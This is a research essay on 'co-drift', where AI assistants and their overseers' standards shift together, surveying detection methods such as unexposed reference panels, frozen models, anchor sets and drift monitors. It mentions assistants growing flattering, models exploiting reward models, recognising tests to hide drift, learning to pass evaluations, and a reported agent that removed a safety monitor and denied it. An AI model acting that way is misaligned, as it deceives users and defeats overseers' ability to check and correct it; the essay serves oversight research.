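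OpenAI (2026) said it was finally retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered what people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not present this retirement as a correction, either. It added that the protesters' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought personality changes and controls for warmth. This is unusually clear evidence for the human half of co-drift, because people who had grown fond of one model influenced the design of its successors through managers' decisions as well as any training on users' clicks.

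Most users moved on, either because they adapted to the newer models or had never cared much which one they used. A few did not, and in October 2026 campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that they could keep it, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

### How moving standards differ from unreliable metrics

This problem differs from the alignment drift hypothesis that Clymer and colleagues examine, in which only the AI drifts while developers keep selecting with the same unreliable metrics.

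Clymer and colleagues argue that alignment is a narrow target, so random changes tend to miss it. Selection can counter this, but only for so long. A language model trained for too long against a fixed reward model learns to exploit its flaws, for instance by using high-scoring words such as "wedding". Similarly, drift may eventually produce misalignment that a fixed test can't detect. But Clymer and colleagues point out that misalignment good enough to pass every test is a narrow target too, so their argument requires there to be many more ways of being secretly misaligned than of being aligned. They knew of no test of that assumption.

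Clymer and colleagues also simulated 10,000 AI agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect the drift. Selection removed the agents that drifted quickly, so the survivors drifted more and more slowly, and alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a small experiment with real models, a Llama model hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the AI agents of the time but might hold for more powerful ones.

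A fixed metric keeps catching the same failures, so an AI can get past it only with failures it could never detect. An overseer whose standard moves may approve next year what she rejected this year, even if the AI hides nothing. Better detectors help less in this case, because even if a new test measured flattery perfectly, she would still have to decide how much is too much, and she would use her present standard.

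In the simulation, selecting against fast drifters helps because those that remain seldom drift. An overseer who adapts will also remove the fast drifters, but the slow ones she keeps can drift any distance, as long as they drift too slowly for her to notice.

Another of Clymer and colleagues' models comes closer to co-drift. In it, training the AI also changes the detector that checks it for misalignment. Each time the detector catches a problem, training makes the AI somewhat more aligned and the detector somewhat less sensitive, until the detector reports that the AI is fully aligned when it has lost much of its alignment. The AI stays aligned if training penalizes a biased detector heavily enough.

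In some kinds of work, human overseers suffer consequences when their standards slip. If a programmer stops minding bugs, her programs will fail. Flattery may also harm her once she stops minding it, but she is less likely to trace that harm to its cause.

### Whether something other than an unmoved person could give warning

If an assistant's advice bankrupts its users, they will notice, however much they have come to like its tone. People can see harms like this whatever their standards are, and for many kinds of AI failure, such harms may be the only baseline overseers need. They are a weaker safeguard against slow changes in values, because somebody has to connect the harm with the assistant, and the people affected may not see it as harm. In the study of Claude conversations, users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. An assistant that had gradually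 become too deferential might do little visible damage until someone brought it a really bad plan, and that evidence might come too late to serve as a warning.

People also adapt at different rates, so some should still object after others have stopped noticing. In the model, anyone whose k is below 0.2 eventually objects. This is an advantage of having many overseers, but it shrinks as the drift slows. At half the speed, only those with k below 0.1 ever object.

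The objectors then have to persuade everyone else. In April 2025, expert testers at OpenAI sensed a problem, but the company sided with the users who didn't. A colleague who hasn't adapted will seem fussy to people who have. Objectors also aren't always the people whose standards have moved least. Some of GPT-4o's defenders may have been among those it had changed most. Disagreement between overseers is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whose standards have moved.

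Records stay the same when an overseer's standards shift. OpenAI was able to undo its update within a day or so because it still had the previous version, and anyone with old transcripts can show that an assistant's answers have changed. But people will judge the change by their current standards, as with the imaginary team's printout.

Records also help only those who can access them. In 2025, OpenAI let outside developers use the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT and said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated copy that would not change. Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026. The most recent dated copy was from November 2024, and OpenAI had removed the changing version in February. Outsiders could therefore no longer test how the model had behaved in the months before the protests. OpenAI was also due to remove the original May 2024 copy on 23 October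 2026, according to 量子位.

The last objection is that part of people's judgment may not depend on the AI at all. Hardt's stable signals are an example, and retraining can recover them under the right conditions. A stable part like this also makes a large difference to the lagging overseer. Suppose the fast adapter still closes a quarter of the gap each month, but something else, perhaps a professional code or a friend who never uses AI, pulls her back towards her original standard by 5% of the distance she has moved from it each month. Her gap then keeps growing slowly instead of levelling off at 4, and reaches 5 in month 14.

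An overseer whose standards move a long way can therefore still raise the alarm, as long as something fixed keeps pulling them back. She raises it late, though, after the assistant has moved 14 units instead of 5. If she relies on her colleagues' sense of what is normal, and they use the same assistant and adapt as fast as she would have alone, their standard follows the assistant too. Her gap then levels off at 4 again, and she never raises the alarm.

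## People with little AI exposure as a reference group

Unlike an overseer's colleagues, people who have hardly used AI may still hold something close to the old standard. Researchers could form a reference panel of such people, keep their exposure low, and compare their judgments with those of exposed people. No AI developer, regulator or research group appears to keep such a panel for overseeing AI. Mitchell and colleagues call for tracking AI users over long periods, but that alone would not provide an unexposed group.

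A panel for the imaginary team's writing assistant could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who have had little contact with AI and record their age, education, skills and past AI use. Everyone rates a first set of the assistant's answers.
2. The researchers pick half of them at random to stay away from AI. The other half use the assistant as they like.
3. Every few months, both groups rate the same answers, some from the latest version and some from older ones, without knowing which version wrote what.
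4. The researchers track how far the difference between the two groups has moved since the start.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting background information before random assignment, because collecting it afterwards introduces bias.

If E is the exposed group's average rating and P is the panel's, the quantity to track at time t is

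(Eₜ − Pₜ) − (E₀ − P₀)

Suppose the exposed group first rates some blunt answers 4.0 out of 10 for rudeness, and the panel rates them 4.2. A year later, the two groups rate the same answers 6.0 and 5.0, respectively. The exposed group's rating has risen by 2.0 points and the panel's by 0.8, a difference of 1.2 points. Changes in the assistant's answers can't explain this difference, because the groups rated the same answers both times. The panel's rise might reflect a general change in manners, or AI's indirect influence. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to correct ratings of AI ideas, but with an unchanged human idea in place of an unexposed group.

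### How many people a panel needs

The experiments on X's algorithm and on political creators moved opinions by about 0.1 standard deviations, so a useful panel should be able to detect a gap of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per group. A gap of 0.3 would require only about 175 per group, and a gap of 0.05 about 6,280.

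The figure of 1,570 per group is for a single comparison. Tracking each person's change since the start adds the noise in the first ratings but removes lasting differences between individuals. If people's first and later ratings have a correlation of 0.5, these effects cancel out and the number stays at 1,570. It falls to about 630 if the correlation is 0.8 and rises to about 2,510 if it is 0.2. People will also drop out. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, the researchers must start with almost 3,070 per group to have 1,570 left after three years.

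### Why low exposure is hard to find and keep

The easiest people to recruit would be those who already avoid AI, but they differ from users in other ways. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. People over 60 and people with lower incomes were also more likely to be non-users. Researchers can adjust for age, education and income more easily than for the dislike of AI that leads some people to avoid it. Random assignment solves this problem only among people willing to accept either using AI or going without it for years, and they may be unusual too.

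Panellists would also be exposed to AI indirectly. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure, a term from air pollution research. AI may rank the news a panellist sees or assess her insurance claim. The greater worry is probably contact with people who use assistants, through emails, articles and conversation. Comparing panellists' vocabulary with a synthetic control, a method used in the podcast study, might show how much of this influence had reached them.

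Ambient exposure makes a panel understate drift. If panellists shift half as far as users do, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations among users produces a gap of only 0.05 between the two groups, and the panel needs four times as many people to detect it. But such a panel can still give warning. In the earlier model of an assistant that becomes more flattering every month, if panellists got used to flattery a tenth as fast as the fast adapter, they would raise the alarm in month 6, only a month after someone who never adapts. After two years, their standard would have moved about 6 units and the fast adapter's 20. The difference between the two standards would eventually stop growing even though both standards and the assistant were still moving, so a steady difference doesn't show that drift has stopped.

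Judging the assistant also exposes panellists to AI. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants' judgements shifted within a single session in which they saw a network's answers. Researchers could replace each panellist after she has rated a few sets of answers, but this would use up unexposed people quickly. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% of American adults already used generative AI for at least one personal purpose.

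People with little AI exposure may also be less competent at judging AI answers. Someone who has never used an assistant may not know that it can invent a source, and may take fluent writing as a sign of careful work. If experienced users rate the same answer lower, it may be because they know more. Training the panel to judge AI would mean exposing it to AI, but researchers could ask questions that require knowledge of the subject instead. A retired business adviser can tell whether comments on a business plan bury its main weakness, even if she doesn't know that software wrote them. Researchers could also plant factual errors in some answers. If both groups catch the same number of errors but disagree about flattery, a difference in competence is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. These methods would work less well for an AI agent's long record of actions on a computer, which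 a newcomer might not be able to follow.

Finally, values change for reasons unrelated to AI. A panel handles this better than old ratings do, because its members live through the same elections, wars and fashions as AI users, and subtracting the panel's change from theirs removes whatever affects both groups equally. It doesn't remove changes that affect one group more. If AI users are younger and young people's manners are changing faster, the gap between the groups will grow even if AI has no effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but years without AI might lead people into different jobs and friendships, which could also change their standards.

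### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The closest existing design asks people who already use AI to stop temporarily. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments on new users will become harder as non-users become scarce. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

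Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and interacted with more people in person. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably.

Two weeks after the pause ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The pause may have had a lasting effect, but the two-week group also reported using AI less. The usage logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. Only 442 of the 625 people answered this survey.

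Zhao and colleagues measured people's social lives and well-being, not their judgments of AI output, so the experiment can't show whether standards recover during a pause. Participants could easily rate a set of answers before and after the pause, but the experiment would need to be larger. About 250 people per group finished the main study, which by the formula above gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 in a single comparison.

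Even then, paused users have had some exposure to AI. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month before the experiment, and during it they could still read what other people wrote with AI. If their ratings moved back during the pause, that would suggest AI had been affecting them. If the ratings stayed the same, the result would be as ambiguous as the one from switching off X's algorithm. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, while hours of daily use made no detectable difference. If standards follow the same pattern, recruiting panellists before they start using AI is better than pausing their use later.

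Participants in the experiment had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and at that rate a panel of 1,570 people would cost about $3.3 million a year. An AI company could afford this, but people might want more money to give up AI for years. Among those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% complied fully. Some people may find it too hard to stop at all. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a small study of heavy users in South Korea, in which the researchers let participants leave at any time because going without AI at work might cause stress. If the most dependent people leave a panel first, those who remain will become less like ordinary users.

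### How Google measured changes in its users

Online platforms have long needed to separate changes in a product from changes in the people using it. Many keep a holdout group, whose members see none of the changes being tested, to measure the combined effect of those changes over time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using Facebook's holdout group to study the effects of advertising.

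*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured whether people learned to ignore its ads. Showing two groups different ads for months and comparing their clicks was not enough. The ads themselves caused an immediate difference in clicks, and small seasonal changes in that difference could hide the slower effect of learning.

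Their first solution was to show both groups the same ads after months of showing them different ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had seen before. The second solution let them track the learning as it happened. Each day they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of people who had otherwise nearly always seen the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ads for months. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so only their past experience differed.

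People's willingness to click on ads approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The adapting overseer's standard would follow the same kind of curve after a single change in the assistant, though clicking on ads is very different from judging candour. *Focus on the Long-Term*, which reports this work, attributes the change in clicking to the quality of the ads people had seen earlier. Google acted on such results and cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. A company can therefore measure how its users have changed early enough to correct its product.

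An AI company could keep some users on an old version for a year, then give a fresh sample of them the new version each day and compare their ratings with those of regular users. But everyone in the experiment would be using AI, so the comparison would miss any effect the old version had already had on people. The design also assumes that the groups don't affect each other. That is reasonable for ads, since one person's clicks hardly change how her neighbour feels about ads, but it fails for co-drift because people on the old version would read emails and documents that others had written with the new one. The old version would also change if it kept learning from everyone's feedback.

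### Rating imaginary cases

Another method is meant to correct for people's different standards without requiring anyone unexposed to AI. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate five imaginary people, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. All five lacked clean drinking water. Alison supported an opposition candidate who was about to win and had promised to deal with the problem, while Moses couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

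The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party. When King and colleagues replaced each answer with its position relative to the respondent's own ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

An overseer could rate her assistant in the same way. The table shows made-up scores for flattery on a scale from 0 to 10.

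| Case | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette of mild flattery | 3 | 1 |
| Vignette of moderate flattery | 6 | 3 |
| Vignette of strong flattery | 9 | 6 |
| Current assistant | 4 | 4 |

The assistant's score is the same in both months, but that score fell between mild and moderate flattery in January and between moderate and strong in December. So the assistant has become more flattering and the overseer more tolerant.

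The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the case they care about. An overseer who is fond of her assistant might break this assumption by judging it more leniently than the imaginary ones. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same amount of flattery in a given vignette, apart from random error. Co-drift could break this assumption too, because an overseer who has stopped noticing opening compliments will see no flattery in a vignette about them, though she may still see it in one about false agreement. The correction works only if she still sees the same flattery and has just changed the number she gives it. Researchers might detect the problem if she began to rank the vignettes in a different order.

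### Asking people to look back

Health researchers use the term response shift for changes in how patients judge their own health. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to educational research in the 1970s. One form of response shift is recalibration, in which a person's internal standard of measurement changes. The "then-test" is meant to measure recalibration. Patients rate their health before a treatment. Afterwards, in one sitting, they rate their current health and re-rate their health before the treatment. The difference between the two ratings made after treatment should show how much their health has changed, because they presumably used the same standard for both. The difference between the original and repeated ratings of their earlier health should show how far their standard has moved.

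*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an imaginary patient, Bill, who rated his health 3 out of 10 six months ago. He now rates it 5, but when asked to rate his earlier health again, in what is called a then-test, he gives it a 9. His ratings at the time suggest he has improved by 2 points, while the then-test suggests he has got worse by 4. He says he hadn't known how bad the symptoms could get. But he had also forgotten how anxious he used to be, so part of the difference is a failure of memory.

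Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested the method's assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered. Patients often used different standards for their current and retrospective ratings. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 by comparing it with her life before cancer, then rated her earlier quality of life 7 by comparing it with her current state. Across all the questions, the standard differed 83 times between the current and retrospective ratings, and 70 times between the original and current ones. Memory was also unreliable, as only 60 of 162 retrospective answers matched both the period and the condition that the patient had originally described. According to *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*,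 nobody has established a valid way to separate recalibration from errors of memory.

In a then-test for AI, an overseer would rate in December how flattering the assistant had been in January. Co-drift would make accurate recall even less likely than it is for patients, because the assistant changed gradually, with no event like an operation to separate "before" from "after". But unlike Bill, who can't feel his old symptoms again, she can reread the assistant's January answers if somebody saved them.

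## Frozen models and fixed test items as a reference

The January answers are one of several things a developer can freeze. Each keeps part of an evaluation constant while the rest can change.

| What the developer keeps | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A set of prompts | The questions | The answers and the people judging them |
| An old model | How that model answers, even on new questions | The people judging its answers |
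| Old prompts and answers with people's ratings | The answers, and a record of how people once judged them | How people would judge them now |
| A judge model | How it scores any given answer | Whether it copes with new kinds of answer |

A frozen checkpoint is a saved copy of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Unlike a file of saved answers, it can respond to new questions. If the imaginary team began to worry in December that its assistant was going along with bad plans, the team could still test how the January version responded to them. A judge model, or AI judge, is a language model that scores other models' answers. An anchor set is a fixed set of test items with stored human labels. A judge rescores these items from time to time to reveal changes in its judging.

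### Telling a changed judge from a changed assistant

Many companies have an AI judge continuously score their product's answers, and staff investigate when the scores fall. But scores may fall because the judge changed, not the product, for instance if the judge's provider updated it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests a way to distinguish the two causes by running two monitors side by side.

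The main monitor tracks the product. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality on any topic falls clearly below its starting level. The second monitor tracks the stronger judge. Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside an anchor set of answers with human ratings. At regular intervals the judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor compares the new score with the stored human rating. Because the anchor answers and their ratings are fixed, changes in the product don't affect the comparison, and only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the ratings.

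To decide when a shift is more than chance, the second monitor in effect places bets. It starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each new score multiplies the money by

1 + λ(q − g)

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q and the bets make no money on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1 in 100. Li ran ten of these bets at once, covering five qualities and two directions, harsher and more lenient. An alarm at 100 units therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. The common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new score has no such protection. It raised false alarms in 75% of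 Li's runs on chat answers in which nothing had changed.

If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the main alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the main alarm goes off, the verdict is that the product changed.

Li tested the method on chat answers and on summaries, with 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the judge slightly more lenient, and the method detected this in all 60 runs on chat answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A stricter scoring instruction was a harder test because it also lowered the product's scores, as a decline in quality would. With the longest waiting period, the method correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and all 120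 on summaries. When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified this in 41 of 60 runs on chat answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

In half of the runs with the stricter instruction, the product had also got worse. The method still returns the verdict "judge" then, because Li reasons that nobody should trust a changed judge's scores of the product. In co-drift, where the overseers and the assistant have both changed, the method could show overseers that their standard had moved, but not how far the assistant had moved.

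Human overseers could use anchors in the same way. The team's six members could rate 200 old answers again every few months, mixed in with new ones. Chen and colleagues similarly used unchanged models to show that the standards of Chatbot Arena's voters were rising. But people's ratings are noisy, and the team might remember some of the answers. Li's second monitor also pools all topics, so it is less likely to detect a judge who has grown lenient only about, say, business plans.

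### Measuring how far a model has moved

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures changes in a model while keeping the questions and the judge fixed. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 on whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings, called probes. Another 35 questions made harmful requests. A separate language model classified every reply as aligned or not, and drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions of the model.

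Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every model answered every probe twice with nothing changed in between. Across 40 model set-ups, the two rounds differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. The difference was statistically significant in two set-ups, about as many as expected by chance. The smallest drift the instrument would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for the steadiest model and 6.5 to 11 points for the others. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

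Kaplan then produced drift on purpose by training small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows the resulting drift in self-interest for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
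| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed a test with fixed questions when reasoning was on, but it gave aligned answers far less often with reasoning off, and readings of its internal activity also showed that it had changed. Testers can therefore miss a large change unless they ask the fixed questions under every setting that people use. Averaging can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, self-interest worsened by about 18 points, while the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

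The judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores. If it makes the same mistakes on both versions, they cancel out when Kaplan subtracts one result from the other. But the instrument can't detect a change that the judge can't see at all, or one in a disposition that no question covers. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could also defeat it. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the rest, but Kaplan didn't try the instrument on a model that was deliberately hiding drift.

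An instrument like this is most useful against slow drift if each new version is compared with the same old one. Suppose an assistant's share of aligned replies falls by one percentage point a month. Comparing each month's version with the one before would usually reveal nothing, since the instrument can't reliably detect changes smaller than three points. Compared with the January version, the assistant would be three points worse in April and twelve points worse the following January. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to undergo new tests if it strays further. The rule would not catch slow drift if the distance were measured from the previous month's version instead.

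Kaplan included only questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. That is possible for accepting shutdown, but much harder for bluntness.

### When taste moves towards the new model

Suppose the team rated the January assistant's answers in January and rates them again in December, along with the December assistant's answers to the same prompts. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

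| | January assistant | December assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in January | 7.0 | 6.0 (never recorded) |
| Judges in December | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The December judges see an improvement of 1.0. By the January standard the assistant got worse by 1.0, but nobody knows this because the January judges never saw the December answers.

The manager notices that the judges now score the old answers half a point lower than they used to. She concludes that they have become stricter and raises the new assistant's score from 7.5 to 8.0, which moves it further from the January judges' verdict of 6.0. Her correction assumes that the judges' standard moved by the same amount for all answers, but their scores fell by 0.5 for the old assistant's answers and rose by 1.5 for the new one's, because they had come to like the way it writes.

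She can't detect her mistake from the three recorded scores. They would be the same if the January judges would have given the new answers 8.0, in which case her correction would have been exactly right. Re-rating old answers can show that judges have become stricter or more lenient in general, but it can miss a change of taste that favours the new model.

The same thing happens when one AI judge replaces another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three AI judges score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but strong ones 0.43 higher. Its scores were 0.11 lower on average, which is indistinguishable from no change. For both Gemma and Qwen, a single formula for converting old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how far proposals' scores moved.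 Zhang and Yang conclude that recalibration can fix a uniform shift in strictness, but that if a new judge ranks items differently, the only remedies are to rescore everything or keep the old judge.

A more varied anchor set would help the manager. If the January set had included some flattering answers, perhaps from another model, the team could rate them again and see whether its opinion of flattery had changed. But somebody would have had to suspect in January that flattery would matter. For qualities nobody foresaw, she needs a judge who still applies the January standard to answers written in December.

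### Whether a frozen judge can stand in for past people

A developer could try to preserve such a judge by training a reward model on scores from its January raters, checking the model against ratings held back from training, and freezing it. In December, the developer would use the frozen model to score the new assistant's answers and estimate the missing number in the table. AI-written emails could change a reference panel's tastes but would not change the frozen model's scoring.

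However, the December answers may be unlike anything the frozen model was trained on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models to pick the correct one. On hard maths problems, every judge was less accurate with answers from newer, stronger models. Training judges on the newer answers improved their accuracy.

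Singh and colleagues could measure the decline because maths problems have right answers. If a frozen judge misjudged a new style of flattery, nobody could check it against the January raters, because their standards would have changed by then. Retraining the judge on new answers would require new ratings, and today's raters would apply their current standards, which the judge was meant to be independent of.

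A frozen judge also preserves the flaws of the raters it imitates. If the January raters already scored flattering answers too highly, the judge will too. The developer must also keep the judge out of the assistant's training, or the assistant may learn to exploit those flaws.

The developer also needs to hold the judge's weights, because a provider can change a rented model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an unannounced update to GPT-4o reversed the result of a small replication, and warns that measurements by a company's AI judge can become invalid within weeks. A newer model is not a safe substitute either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive AI judges and found that most upgrades did not reliably improve accuracy.

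### Keeping references available and intact

Outsiders often lose access to old models before a slow drift would become obvious. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examine 22 model retirements from three providers and find a median time from release to retirement of about 16 months, with 17 of the models lasting less than two years. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to its retired models fail, although some partner platforms set their own retirement dates. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui note that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model itself usable.

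The documents can't show how a retired model would have judged a new case, and its official replacement may judge differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared one model's decisions to approve or decline 50 cases with those of the replacement that the hosting company recommended. The replacement reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approval to refusal. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference. A company that retires a model may still have the weights and be able to run it. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public.

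Anchor sets are easier to store, but they can leak into training. The newer Qwen judge in Zhang and Yang's study recognised 29% of the research proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. The proposals may have been in its training data, though it might also have identified them from their content. A judge that has seen an anchor's human label could reproduce it even if its general standard had changed, and the anchors would then fail to reveal the change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if evaluators continuously test assistants that keep learning while in use, the tests become part of what the assistants learn from, and they may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safe. A developer could reduce these risks by dividing its anchors into sealed batches and opening a new one each year.

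Li notes that a judge may disagree with the stored anchor labels because people's idea of a good answer has changed, and suggests having people relabel the anchors from time to time. This is sensible for checking that an AI judge agrees with current opinion, but someone looking for co-drift must also keep the old labels, because the evidence is the difference between the old and new labels.

Netflix's checks on its AI judges show how that evidence can go unused. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that vet short texts telling viewers why Netflix recommends a title. During tests, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts a week. If a judge agrees with the majority much less than individual raters do, Netflix retunes it. Netflix also adds the new ratings to the tuning data. When a problem recurs,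 experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow.

This procedure keeps the judges in line with the current raters. If the raters' standards drifted, retuning would shift the judges' standards too, and the two could go on agreeing. Netflix could check for such drift by having current raters rescore some of the roughly 900 original texts without seeing the first labels. Any difference might come from the revised guidelines rather than a change in the raters' taste, so the company would also need to keep every earlier version of the guidelines and have some raters apply the original one.

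## Written specifications as a reference

Netflix wrote its guidelines for one kind of short text, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a written specification that covers almost everything their assistants do. Unlike a frozen model, which preserves how an assistant used to answer, a specification records what its developer was aiming for. Outsiders can read it without access to the weights, and it outlasts the models. If the imaginary team had written down in January that the assistant must name a plan's main weakness first, its members could have checked the December version against that sentence, however much they had come to like kind words.

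The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override the root rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Even a hint, such as one in a user's history, can override guidelines, which cover matters such as tone. Instructions on truthfulness and objectivity rank between these two levels. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), only an explicit request can override them, so that they don't drift unnoticed.

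Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, but it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

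### How developers use the text

Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested how well such training carries over to new situations. In experiments on older Claude models, training on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas, and training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut it to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. Developers may therefore learn little from testing a model on cases like those it was trained on.

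OpenAI also uses its Model Spec to grade model answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations on 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer using the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric explaining what counts as compliance in that case. It scores the answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. In one conversation, a user asks for three haikus after the developer has limited the assistant to one per reply, so only a reply with one haiku passes.

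GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Guo and Wolfe think most of this increase is real improvement, but they expected some increase anyway because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models. A score can rise because newer models follow the text more closely or because the developer has revised the text to fit how its models already behave. If a developer edited its specification to match its newest model's behaviour, that model would score very well.

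Outsiders can use a published specification to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a mistake or intended, but they still need evidence of what the models do. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how they make models follow their specifications and how far they succeed. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI published the latest version on 29 October 2026, a week after disclosing that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

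### When the words stay and the readers move

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft of the spec on 8 May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the spec's defaults. This clause is directly relevant to co-drift, and its meaning can shift even if nobody edits it.

Suppose someone on the team asks for help planning a second shop, and the assistant replies that the first shop doesn't earn enough to pay for it. In January the team would probably call that useful information. By December the team is used to an assistant that goes along with its plans, so the same reply may feel like pressure. The team would now say that the blunt answer breaks the rule and a flattering one follows it.

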